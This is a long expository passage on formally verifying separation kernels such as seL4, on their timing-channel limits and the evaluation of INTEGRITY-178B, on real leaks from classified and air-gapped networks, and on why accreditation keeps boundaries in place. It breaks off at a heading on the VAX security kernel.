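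The obvious property to prove is that the running partition can reach only its own blocks of memory. Rushby showed that this proof still succeeds if the kernel no longer saves and restores the registers when it switches partitions, because the proof covers only memory blocks. The next partition could then read data left in the registers. A second method, information flow analysis, gives every variable a classification and rejects any operation that could move data from one classification to another. It catches this leak but also rejects the correct kernel, because switching partitions requires access to both partitions' data.

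Rushby's own method compares the shared machine with a private one. He defined what each partition sees. Red's view of the register is R while Red is running and Red's save area at all other times, and the same goes for Black. On a private machine a handover does nothing, so on the shared machine it must leave both views unchanged. Take a handover from Red to Black:

| | Before | After a correct handover | After a handover without copying |
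|---|---|---|---|
| R | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Red's save area | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Black's save area | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red's view | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Black's view | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In the last column, Black's view has changed from 0 to 7 because of something Red did. The prover has to show that this cannot happen, so the proof fails.

Rushby also considered a handover that sets the register to zero instead of restoring it. A kernel that always does this is secure too, because each partition always finds a zero when it returns. But a kernel that offers both kinds of handover is insecure, because Black can leave a 1 in the register and check for it on its next turn, and Red can send a bit by choosing which handover to use. The leak arises only when both operations are available, so a proof has to consider the whole set of operations together.

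### Proof of separability

Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, turned this comparison into a general method, which requires six conditions to hold for every partition. For Red, they are:

1. Red must be able to describe the effect of its own operations completely in terms of things it knows about.
2. Operations carried out for Red must have no effect that another partition can perceive.
3. Only Red's devices may change what Red sees.
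4. If two states of the machine look the same to Red, input from a device must not make them look different.
5. Red's devices must not be able to tell apart two states that look the same to Red.
6. The choice of Red's next operation must depend only on Red's own state.

The toy kernel without copying violates the second condition. The conditions about devices matter because, as Rushby noted, attackers had found real systems weakest in handling devices and interrupts, and earlier proof methods left both out.

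He derived the conditions for a simplified machine that receives all its input at the start. He could find no transparent definition of security from which to derive conditions for a machine with realistic devices, so he asserted a slightly different set and argued that experience with the simpler case justified it.

The method's definition of isolation originally required Red's output to be the same in any two runs where its input was the same, whatever the other partitions did. Rushby then weakened it twice. He first collapsed repeated outputs, so that 5, 5, 5, 8 and 5, 8, 8 both count as 5, 8. The definition therefore ignores how long Red waits between outputs, and any signal another partition sends by making it wait. He then compared two runs only until one of them stops, so a partition that freezes the machine does not violate the definition either.

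He made both changes knowingly. He wrote that timing channels are typically noisy and slow, and that a simple kernel could not remove them completely. Mullen's demonstration on Multics, which passed typed text between programs with only an occasional lost letter, suggests that he underrated these channels.

Strict isolation is also too strong a requirement for a real system, because partitions have to communicate. Rushby proposed cutting the permitted communication lines on paper and proving that the partitions are then isolated, which would show that no other lines existed. Another version drops the second condition for one permitted operation. Rushby called it ad hoc and hoped that new work by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer would give it a formal basis.

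### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer's property, which they published in 1982, is called noninterference. It compares a run of the system with an imaginary run in which some users did nothing. Write α for a sequence of actions, and purge(α, *u*) for the same sequence without the actions of anyone who is not allowed to affect *u*. The system is secure if, for every α and every *u*,

output(α, *u*) = output(purge(α, *u*), *u*)

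In the toy machine, Red loads 7 into R and hands over control, and Black then reads 7. If we delete Red's load, Black reads something else, so the machine fails to separate Red from Black.

This definition does not work well for a system with a downgrader, where the policy lets High send to the downgrader and the downgrader send to Low, but does not let High send to Low directly. Suppose the analyst saves the spy's report at High, the downgrader releases the one-line warning, the analyst adds the spy's name to the report, and a soldier at Low reads the warning. Purging all of High's actions leaves the downgrader with nothing to release, so the soldier's screen changes and the test rejects a system that is working as intended.

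Rushby's 1992 version, which built on earlier work by Haigh and Young, purges more selectively. It keeps an action by High if the downgrader acts afterwards and could have passed its effect on. It therefore keeps the saved report in the sequence but removes the spy's name, which the analyst added after the release. The soldier must see the same thing with or without the name.

This property, like the profile's permission tables, controls only the route information takes, so someone still has to judge what the downgrader releases.

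### From models to code

The first attempts at such proofs were far from complete. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that a project at UCLA in the late 1970s spent five person-years and completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. The simplifications it needed made the kernel about ten times slower. The KSOS contract required only illustrative proofs about the code. Rushby thought this was backwards for a small kernel, because its design is obviously secure and the dangers all lie in details like the handover.

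Later projects proved more, but some linked their proofs to the code more closely than others. The Naval Research Laboratory's 2006 kernel, written for an embedded device, has about 3,000 lines of code. Its developers produced machine-checked proofs of five properties, covering improper flow of information into or out of a partition, improper transfer of control between partitions, the reuse of shared resources, and the integrity of the kernel. The proofs concern an abstract model, and a pen-and-paper argument connects the model to the code.

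A buyer could easily misread the name of one of the five properties, "temporal separation". *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) describes it as letting partitions use a resource in turn, with the kernel wiping the resource between turns. A kernel could do that perfectly and still leak information through timing.

| Product | Size | What the proof is about | Link from the proof to the product |
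|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Research Laboratory kernel | About 3,000 lines | Five separation properties of an abstract model | Pen-and-paper argument |
| AAMP7, a processor with a separation kernel built in | Hardware | Information flow in a low-level design | Inspection by people |
| INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel from Green Hills | Zhao and colleagues found no figure | Information flow in a detailed handwritten model | Careful informal argument |
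| seL4, a general-purpose microkernel | About 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language | Correct behaviour, then information flow | Proof checked by computer, down to the C code and most of the compiled program |

Klein and colleagues, who built seL4, argue that with only an informal link between model and code, the code may contain a mistake that the model does not, or a programmer may later change the code without anyone updating the model. Their point is sound, though they have an interest in the comparison. Even EAL7 does not require a formal link to the code, as Zhao (2015) also explains in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*.

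### What the seL4 proofs established

The seL4 team described the kernel in an abstract specification of what each operation should do, a more detailed specification of how, and the C code. They then proved refinement between each pair, meaning that the less detailed version allows every behaviour of the more detailed one. The proof assistant Isabelle checked each step. A later tool compared the compiled program with the C code, so the argument no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

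Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries. The team expected a second kernel of this kind to need about 6 person-years of proof.

The defects found are good evidence that the proof was worth doing. Internal student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code. The proof then exposed 144 more. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places somebody forgot to update. In one case, the programmer tested for the wrong value when checking that no device had interrupted. Many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. All were in a small program written by specialists who knew somebody would try to prove it correct.

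If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel does exactly what its abstract specification describes, and it cannot crash, loop forever, or be broken by a malformed request from a program. The proof did not establish whether the specification is secure, a question the team took up next.

The team first proved that a program can change only what it has permission to change, which took 7.4 person-months. Proving that secrets do not leak took 40.7 person-months. The team completed that proof in November 2012 and published it in 2013. It uses a form of noninterference, which requires that if two states of the machine look the same to partition *P*, and also to the running partition *Q* when *Q* may send to *P*, they still look the same to *P* after one step.

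The kernel did not pass at first because its original scheduler could choose the next program based on what other partitions were doing. One partition could therefore signal to another by influencing the scheduler's choice. The team replaced this scheduler with a fixed rotation between partitions and used priorities only to choose among programs within a partition.

The specification posed a subtler obstacle because it left some choices open to give programmers freedom. Suppose it allows either 0 or 1 as the value of a variable that Black can read. A kernel could then satisfy the specification and still leak Red's secret bit by setting the variable to 0 when the bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise. The team therefore had to write a version of the specification without such choices wherever a partition could see the result, and repair the earlier proofs to match. This took nearly as long as the confidentiality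 proof.

Klein and colleagues admit that, apart from the new scheduler, the information-flow proof did not make seL4 more secure. The proof is valuable because it provides evidence that the kernel enforces separation and lists the conditions under which that result holds.

### What the proofs assume

Some of these conditions restrict how a buyer can use the kernel. Every interrupt except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to repeatedly check their devices. Devices must not copy data directly into memory. No partition may be able to destroy something it shares with another, since the other could read its disappearance as a signal. Klein and colleagues say such limits are common in separation kernels, but they would be awkward in a guard that handles fast network traffic.

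Other conditions concern parts of the system that the team did not verify:

- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up;
- the short routines in assembly language;
- the operations that clear the cache and the processor's record of memory addresses;
- the hardware.

The assembly routines include those that save and restore the registers when the kernel switches programs, which is the step the toy kernel got wrong. In seL4 this code is short, people have read and run it many times, and other researchers have verified similar code, so the risk is probably low. But a reader who hears that a kernel has been proved correct would expect the proof to include this code.

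The proofs also apply only to particular versions. In 2014 they covered seL4 running on a single core of two generations of ARM processor, and a version for Intel processors was unverified. Zhao and colleagues counted 20 separation kernels, most of which now support several cores, and listed multicore verification as an open challenge. Buyers therefore often run kernels on hardware for which the strongest kind of proof does not exist.

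Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. When the team altered how programs reply to each other, the change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to reverify, 17% of the original proof effort. Small, self-contained changes took much less work. For example, one new system call took a day to write and less than a week to verify.

### Leaks in a specification

Klein and colleagues note the cynic's complaint that a proof of correctness shows only that the code has no more bugs than its specification. The complaint applies to ARINC 653, the standard interface for partitioned avionics kernels. In 2016, Zhao and colleagues modelled its communication services in Isabelle and tried to prove that the services do not leak information. They found flaws in the standard itself and confirmed them in two open-source kernels that follow it.

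One of the leaks works like the one in the buffered gateway discussed with the Pump. Suppose the configuration lets Secret send messages to Top Secret through a queue and permits nothing in the other direction. When the queue is full, the standard requires the kernel to return that status to the sender. A Trojan horse in the Top Secret partition can leave the queue full to send a 1 or empty it to send a 0, and a program at Secret can read the bit by trying to send a message. A kernel that follows the standard exactly has this leak, so a proof that it follows the standard would not reveal it.

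The designer can make the kernel return the same response in both cases, but then the sender never learns that a message was lost. A data diode forces the same choice, and software separation on one machine does not avoid it. Avionics designers wrote the standard mainly to stop faults from spreading, and an accurate error message serves that purpose better.

### Timing

seL4's models contain no clock. Klein and colleagues say that the theorem therefore establishes very little about timing channels, that seL4 has known timing channels, and that the result is "not an iron-clad statement of security". The models also omit the contents of the cache. The proof requires them to account for any hidden state that the kernel reads and then reveals to a partition, because it would appear as an unexplained choice in the specification, but the proof can miss state that the kernel never touches.

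Members of the same group then measured timing channels, which the proof had left out. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) reports 2,000 hours of observations on seL4 and tests of several defences on several processors. Defences that had worked very well a few processor generations earlier were less effective on newer chips, which also had new channels. The 2018 disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use traces left in the cache by instructions the processor started and then abandoned, brought much wider attention to the same concern.

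Ge, Yarom and colleagues proposed a fuller remedy in *Time Protection* (2019). The kernel clears the core's own caches whenever it switches partitions. It divides the larger shared cache by giving each partition only memory pages that map to its own part of that cache. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel's code, because a partition could otherwise learn which system calls another had made from the traces they left in the cache.

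Clearing a cache creates a further channel, because the time it takes depends on what the last partition did. If a cache has 512 lines and writing a changed line back to memory takes 10 nanoseconds, clearing takes about 5 microseconds when Red has changed every line and almost no time when it has changed none. Black could learn one bit from when its turn begins. The kernel therefore always waits as long as the worst case would take, which is only about 0.05% of a 10-millisecond turn.

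These measures depend on the kernel being able to clear or divide all processor state affected by earlier activity, and the team found that current processors do not fully allow this. Partitions on different cores can also slow each other down by competing for the path to memory, which ordinary hardware cannot divide. In 2023 Buckley, Sison and colleagues formalised time protection in a way that can connect to seL4's information-flow proofs. A kernel's proof could then cover many timing channels, but it would need a guarantee from the chip maker about how the processor behaves.

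A kernel of this size can be free of the ordinary errors that let one partition read another's memory, and seL4's proof is the best evidence of it. Nobody has yet shown that such a kernel can also prevent timing leaks on the processors that most buyers use. A buyer separating Top Secret from Secret might reasonably accept that risk, since an attacker first needs a Trojan horse in the Top Secret partition and a program listening in the Secret one. The risk is harder to accept if the second partition faces the internet.

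### The INTEGRITY-178B evaluations

Most buyers cannot read a proof, so they rely on an official evaluation. In 2008, Green Hills obtained a certificate for INTEGRITY-178B at EAL6+ against the U.S. separation kernel protection profile. According to the company, the work took more than three years and cost millions of dollars. A later version received a certificate in 2011.

An evaluation against the profile covers several things that seL4's proofs do not, such as recovery from failures and the delivery of genuine copies. The NSA also had its own experts attack the product. However, the evaluators accepted an informal link between the formal model and the code. A buyer with very valuable secrets would want both a proof and an evaluation.

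The 2008 certificate covered the kernel on one PowerPC board. A firm that moved the kernel to a board with a different processor or devices would have had to argue that the findings still applied. IBM's PR/SM has the same problem, but it is more serious for a separation kernel because so many of the remaining leaks come from the hardware.

### What the 2011 withdrawal proves

The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011 and stopped certifying kernels against it. The agency said that conforming to the profile did not by itself give enough confidence that national security information would be safe in the larger system built around the kernel.

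Sceptics can fairly read this as evidence against the MILS hope of building systems from separately evaluated parts. If the agency that wrote the requirements did not think a conforming kernel established much about the finished system, the certificate was worth less to a buyer than its price.

Supporters can answer that the NSA did not report a flaw in any evaluated kernel. Its reason for the withdrawal concerned what surrounds the kernel, and the designers of MILS had always said that the integrator must still argue that the whole system is secure. Zhao and colleagues add that the agency still recommended separation kernels for security-critical systems after the withdrawal.

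I think the supporters' reading is closer to the stated reason, although it does not help them much in practice. The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether software separation holds, but stronger evidence that a certificate for the kernel alone is not enough for an official to accredit the whole system. The proofs have the same limit, because Klein and colleagues assume that somebody has configured seL4 correctly. To make configuration easier, they proved the design of a program that sets up the partitions from a written description, but they have not yet proved its code.

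### The helicopter test

The best-known attempt to attack a complete system built this way came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They moved the existing software into partitions and rewrote or verified the most critical parts.

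The programme then gave professional attackers full control of a partition running Linux, as if they had already broken into the least protected part of the aircraft. They tried to escape the partition and interfere with the helicopter. After six weeks they could crash their own partition, but they had not escaped from it or disrupted anything else.

The result is more persuasive than the NetTop trials because the host separating the guests was far larger in those trials, and because the attackers here had a realistic foothold, such as a malicious email might provide. Rushby's warning about tests still applies, since the attackers could show only what their own methods would achieve in the time they had. They were also trying to take control of an aircraft, whereas a spy on a machine with several classification levels could leave everything running normally while a Trojan horse leaked a key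 through the cache. The test did not measure such leaks. It is good evidence for using separation kernels to keep an intruder away from the controls, but much weaker evidence that they keep secrets.

### Artificial intelligence on both sides

AI could reduce the effort that proofs require. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in a December 2025 blog post that AI would make formal verification common. Language models often make things up, but a proof checker such as Isabelle rejects an invalid proof, so a false step wastes time without compromising safety. In the first of seL4's two main proofs, 80% of the effort went into finding and establishing facts that stay true throughout the kernel's operation, and 20% into comparing the two descriptions. Models that could propose such facts and repair proofs after a change would remove much of the work of keeping a kernel verified.

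Kleppmann expected that as proofs became easier, the difficulty would move to writing the specification. The ARINC 653 leak supports this view, since the error was in the specification. Easier proofs would also still rest on assumptions about registers, caches and chips, unless people used the saved effort to prove those parts as well.

AI also makes flaws easier to find. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Defenders can use such tools before release, but attackers can run them against products already in service, which their owners patch slowly because each change may need a new assessment.

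This favours verified kernels over large unverified hosts like the one in NetTop, because a flaw-finder will find nothing in code that has no flaws of the kind it looks for. Attackers would turn instead to the code around the kernel, which has no proofs in most installations. That includes start-up routines, device drivers, programs that share a screen or a disk, and the parsers inside guards.

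## Whether classified networks leak through the boundary or around it

A proof or an official evaluation covers attacks on the boundary itself, but the best-known breaches of classified and isolated networks bypassed it. Malware came in on removable drives, cleared people carried secrets out, and officials sent sensitive details from their own phones.

Defenders of strict boundaries take leaks on smuggled discs as a sign that the boundaries work, since a thief who could get data through a guard would not need to smuggle it out. Critics reply that boundaries cause some of the leaks, because people who can't do their work across a boundary find a way around it.

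### The 2008 infection of American military networks

In October 2008, NSA analysts found a worm called agent.btz on the military's Secret network, where it was trying to contact its makers for instructions. The worm spread by copying itself from thumb drives to computers and from those computers to other thumb drives. According to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), it had also reached JWICS, the Top Secret network.

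Officials gave different accounts of how the malicious code got in. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put it on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Nakashima's sources thought it more likely that someone in Afghanistan had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that introduced the code.

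Some of the people who cleaned up the infection doubted that it was a spy operation. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, noted that agent.btz was a variant of a worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk. Administrators could have contained it by turning off autorun, the Windows feature that starts a program when someone plugs in a drive. Lynn insisted that the worm was linked to a foreign intelligence service. He agreed that it was not very capable, but said this made his point, because even a weak worm had got in.

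The clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who led the command responsible for defending the networks, asked how many computers were on them and still had no answer more than a month later.

It is uncertain whether any secrets got out. Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that the worm had reached its controllers or delivered documents. One officer told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had collected and whether any had left. The classified networks had very few connections to the internet, so although the worm had bypassed the boundary to get in, the boundary may well have stopped it from reporting back. But investigators could not count their computers, so they might have missed a successful transmission.

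Critics can also cite this case. Garamone (2010), in *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, reported Lynn's explanation that the person with the drive was transferring data from the unclassified network to the classified one. A diode can carry this ordinary upward traffic, and it would probably have kept the worm out, because the user would have sent only the chosen files and the worm depended on Windows running it from a drive.

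The Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide from November 2008 until February 2010. Officers in the field objected because many of them used the drives to download combat imagery and share after-action reports.

### Stuxnet and other malware on USB drives

In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB drives. A flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons let it run as soon as somebody viewed a drive's contents.

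Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything back. SecurityWeek reported that it also collected information about engineering projects on the computers it infected. A diode that only lets data out of a plant blocks an attacker on the office network, but it does not stop malware on a drive that somebody carries in.

The security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known malware families built for air-gapped networks and counted 17. All of them were for spying, ran on Windows, and used USB drives to cross the gap. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or autorun. A typical attack works like this:

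1. The attackers infect an internet-connected computer in the target organisation, often with a malicious email attachment.
2. The malware waits for somebody to insert a USB drive and copies itself onto it.
3. Somebody carries the drive to the isolated network. The malware runs there, either through a flaw in Windows or because the user opens a decoy document. It then collects files and hides them on the drive.
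4. When the drive returns to the first computer, the malware there sends the files to the attackers.

In about half of the malware families, data can only travel outwards, so the attackers cannot send new commands. In the others, the drive also carries commands back in. In a few cases, the attackers used no connected computer and seem to have had someone on site to handle the drive.

These attacks have continued. Goodin (2024), in *Two never-before-seen tools, from same group, infect air-gapped devices*, reported that GoldenJackal, a group that may be Russian, used one set of tools against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and a largely different set against a government body in the European Union three years later.

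ESET's review is strong evidence about how attackers cross an air gap, but it can't show whether they prefer drives to guards, because it counted only malware that communicates with an isolated machine by a covert offline method. Malware that got data out through a guard would not meet that definition.

### Laboratory signals across air gaps

Researchers have also shown that an infected computer can send data without any drive or cable. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University has published many ways to do this using heat, sound, light or radio emissions. Rates range from a few bits an hour for heat to thousands of bits a second for blinking lights. Most of the methods work over a few metres, though a camera with a clear view of a light can pick up the signal from further away.

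At 10 bits a second, a gigabyte of documents would take about 25 years to leak. Such a channel might still be enough to steal an encryption key or a password, but a thief who wants whole files would do better to copy them to a drive.

All these methods require the attacker to infect the isolated computer first and to have a receiver close by. In an experiment, the researchers install the program themselves and choose where to put the receiver, so their results show that the channel works under those conditions but not how often a spy manages to create them. An attacker who got in by USB drive already has a faster way to get data out.

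ESET found no publicly documented attack that used such a signal, although people have alleged some. It advised organisations to block the methods that known malware uses before working on the theoretical ones. That seems sensible for most networks. A government that expects a well-funded spy service to target its encryption keys has more reason to pay for shielding as well.

### Cleared insiders

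Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, could read far more than her work required through her account on the Secret network, including war reports and diplomatic cables from around the world. In 2010 she gave hundreds of thousands of these documents to WikiLeaks. She told her court-martial that she copied files to rewritable CDs. She began in January, while the thumb-drive ban was still in force, but the computers she used could write discs. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* pointed out that this leak on removable media came after a ban on one kind of removable storage.

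Edward Snowden had broad access to the NSA's internal network through his job as a contract system administrator in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of documents. He wrote in his 2019 memoir that he had smuggled the files out on tiny memory cards.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had a Top Secret clearance. He posted intelligence on the chat service Discord, first by typing out passages and later by photographing printed documents he had taken home. Air Force investigators reported in 2023 that several of his supervisors had known he was looking at intelligence unrelated to his job.

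All three already had accounts on the high network, and the information left the building on discs, memory cards or paper, so even a perfect guard would not have stopped the leaks. Stricter control of disc drives and printers might have, as might an alarm for bulk copying.

These cases give some support to the advocates of labelled data. Manning and Teixeira did the kind of browsing that Landwehr had warned about, and software that checked need-to-know for each item would probably have refused them most of what they took. It would have helped less against Snowden, a system administrator, because someone has to administer the access system. After Manning's leak, the State Department instead increased separation by cutting the Secret network's access to its cable database.

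### Officials on Signal

On March 15, 2025, about two hours before the first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the launch and strike times in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had added by mistake.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) traced the details in Hegseth's message to an email that US Central Command had sent over the Secret network the night before, marked Secret and not releasable to foreign nationals. The message repeated some of the email's timings and one of its phrases. Hegseth had moved the information from a classified system to his personal phone himself, so no cross-domain guard could check it.

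The inspector general concluded that Hegseth had the authority to decide that the information did not need classification, and Hegseth stated that he had done so. But the inspector general also found that he had broken the department's rule against sending nonpublic information from a personal phone through an unapproved app. His spokesman called the result a "TOTAL exoneration", and Defense One (2025) responded by quoting the finding that he had broken the rule. The strikes went ahead as planned, but the inspector general judged that if the Houthis had obtained the message, they might have moved people out of the way or countered the aircraft.

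Convenience is a likelier explanation for this case than missing equipment, since one message from a phone reached the whole group at once. Hegseth was in a secure room at his home with several approved ways to reach the other officials, and an aide was there to set up the calls. One message in the chat told the members to check their "high side inboxes", so they also had classified accounts.

Earlier cases fit the critics' argument better. The inspector general also reviewed seven reports from 2021 to 2024 on staff who had used unapproved systems, and the causes varied:

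| Setting and year of report | What staff did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Telework in the pandemic, 2021 | Used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops, printers and phones | Some offices had not prepared for mass telework |
| Defense Digital Service, 2021 | Discussed official business on an unapproved app | Four of the director's 11 subordinates described a perception that the aim was to avoid disclosure and records rules |
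| Regional commands and foreign partners, 2022 | Used messaging systems that the department did not control | Approved tools did not meet all the commands' needs, and partners had trouble using them |
| Department phones, 2023 | Used unapproved apps for official messages | No comprehensive policy, and too little training |
| A base in Romania moving aid to Ukraine, 2024 | Mishandled classified data and sent official information from personal devices | No classification guidance for the mission, and no suitable equipment |

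In three of the five cases, people lacked a workable approved tool. The Romania case is the most important for classified networks, because the inspector general found that staff there had mishandled classified information as well as sensitive data. The other four mostly concern official information in general, so they are weaker evidence about leaks of secrets.

The companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), found that 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports were still open in September 2025. It called for approved tools that are easy to use, work on mobile devices and can reach foreign partners. The department's chief information officer conceded that the department's current tools do not fully meet the commands' need to exchange secure unclassified messages with coalition partners.

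### Flaws in the boundary products

Boundary products have flaws too, but the public knows much more about those in commercial products. In 2014 an American government advisory described a flaw in the proxy server sold with Fox's data diode. The product's EAL7+ certificate does not cover this server. A malicious web page could create new administrators or change permissions if a logged-in proxy administrator opened it. Fox issued a corrected version. The flaw did not allow data to travel backwards through the diode, so it threatened the delivery of data more than the secrecy of the receiving network.

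Guards contain far more code than diodes and have to read complicated files, so they probably have more flaws. But a government that found a hole in a guard protecting its secrets would have good reason to keep quiet about it. A buyer can therefore learn very little about how safe guards are from a short public list of flaws.

### Testing the two explanations

A leak on a disc is no evidence against a guard, as its defenders rightly say, but it is only weak evidence that the guard works. An attacker who can get in with a thumb drive has no reason to risk exposing an expensive method of defeating the guard, and would choose the drive whether the guard was excellent or merely harder to beat than the drive.

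The critics' explanation best fits cases where someone was trying to do a legitimate job, such as the transfer in the Middle East that Lynn described, the base in Romania and the commands that could not reach their partners. It does not explain the leaks by Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, who meant to disclose what they took and would have had no use for a better approved route.

Even where people bypassed the boundary because approved transfers were inconvenient, removing it might not have helped. If the Secret network had been open to the internet in 2008, the worm's makers could have sent it instructions directly. An easy approved route for upward transfers would have removed the inconvenience at much less risk. Supporters of diodes and guards can accept this, since they want people to use those products instead of discs. The case for fewer boundaries is stronger for coalition partners,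 because no approved network reaches them.

### Missing data

Investigators learn about leaks much more easily when the documents appear in public, as they did with Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, than when a spy secretly passes them to a foreign government. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest in 2001. She memorized documents at work and typed them up at home, so a guard or a search of her bag would have found nothing.

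Malware can also stay hidden for years. SecurityWeek reported that one USB tool dated back to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. ESET finds new malware largely through reports that its products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers do not send them.

ESET knows about three of the 17 malware families it lists only from leaked CIA documents, which describe their use between 2013 and 2016. It has never found a sample of any of them. This rare evidence from the attackers' side suggests that the true total is well above 17, although three is a small number and the CIA may be unusually good at hiding its tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave the documents to WikiLeaks, so the evidence exists because of a cleared insider.

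Leaks through guards may be even harder to notice. Suppose that 100 leaks happened on removable media and another 100 through data hidden in messages that guards had approved. If investigators discovered and publicised 30 of the first kind and 2 of the second, removable media would look 15 times as dangerous, although the two routes had leaked equally often. Nobody knows the real detection rates, and leaks through guards could instead be easier to detect, because guards keep logs and a thumb drive may leave no trace.

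Researchers also have no comparison group for measuring how many leaks a guard prevents. They would need similar networks without a guard, holding equally valuable secrets and facing the same attackers, and no government would set that up. A government could, however, count removable-media violations at several bases before and after they get an approved transfer service, and compare them with bases still waiting for one. If violations fell sharply with the service, the difficulty of moving files by approved means would look like an important cause.

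The Pentagon's inspector general asked for a department-wide assessment of how many staff use unapproved messaging for official business. The office of the under secretary for intelligence and security said it could not do this. It offered instead to carry out a smaller risk assessment and add two questions to a future request for data.

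## Why accreditation keeps the boundaries in place

Nobody can count the leaks that a guard prevents, so neither officials nor critics can show whether a strict boundary is worth its cost. Officials have kept the boundaries anyway and tightened the rules for guards. Meanwhile, they have given up high-assurance evaluation of operating systems and kernels, which might have let one computer replace several.

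### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the boundaries are worth the money. Nobody can take back a stolen war plan or the name of a spy, and the thief may be a foreign intelligence service with years to spend. Let *L* be the loss from one breach and *C* the yearly cost of a boundary, including the work it slows down. Let *d* be the chance in a given year that the boundary stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, and *s* the chance that the attacker then gets the same secrets another way, perhaps on a thumb drive. The boundary is worth having if

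*d* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose a breach would cost $10 billion and the boundary costs $50 million a year. If *d* is 2%, the boundary pays for itself as long as *s* is below 75%. If *d* is 0.4%, it never does, even if the attacker has no other way in. Nobody has good estimates of *d* or *s*, so officials and critics can use the inequality to reach opposite conclusions about almost any boundary. There is at least an old estimate of the cost. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) reports that in 1972 the Anderson Panel put the cost of having no secure multilevel computers at $100 million a year.

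Another explanation is that the American government can demand what no ordinary customer could, because it buys the equipment, writes the rules and judges whether a product meets them. O'Reilly's *The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* notes that a standard becomes important very quickly when the government that wrote it is also one of the largest customers. A bank probably couldn't find a supplier willing to spend ten years on an evaluation.

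Another possible reason is that the accrediting official signs for the risk. If secrets leak through a connection, everyone can see who approved it. If the official refuses the connection and troops get a map a day late, the harm falls on other people, and few of them will trace it back to the refusal. An official who considers blame for a leak 1,000 times as bad as blame for a delay will refuse unless the chance of a leak is below about 1 in 1,000, regardless of the map's value to the troops.

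Change may also cost too much. Agencies have already paid for separate networks, trained people to run them and written rules that assume the networks are separate. One organisation cannot easily drop a boundary that other organisations' rules depend on.

### What the Orange Book's writers expected

The history of the *Orange Book* can help test these explanations, because the book was meant to give officials computers they could trust with several classification levels at once. The Air Force had first hoped to fund such a computer itself, using a version of Multics with a security kernel. Some senior Air Force executives thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the funding collapsed in 1976. Steve Walker, who took over the Pentagon's computer security policy, then chose a cheaper strategy in which companies would build the products and the government would grade them.

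Walker considered putting the evaluation centre in the civilian standards agency rather than the NSA. By his account, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said he would go to the President to prevent that. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981 and published the *Orange Book* in August 1983.

Its class C2 covered ordinary commercial systems in which users decided who could read their files and the computer kept an audit record. B1, which the centre's staff called "mandatory access control training wheels", added classification labels and the rule against writing data to a lower classification level. Serious multilevel use began at B2, and A1 required a formal proof about the design. The centre expected vendors to get a C2 rating quickly, add labels, and then move up as demand grew.

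The first evaluation results surprised the vendors. A 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on for its mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1. According to Lipner, people at the time thought this was because RACF did not ensure that a new file contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the machine too much.

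Evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the *Orange Book* required very little at those classes. Vendors hired people to write documents that their programmers did not use. A 1988 entry on the forum that evaluators shared with vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The evaluators did not pay for the extra work, so they had little reason to ask for less.

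By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had completed evaluation at B2 or above. SCOMP, a secure minicomputer, was the first product to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 SCOMPs and never broke even on them. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so Honeywell aimed for B3.

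### The VAX security kernel

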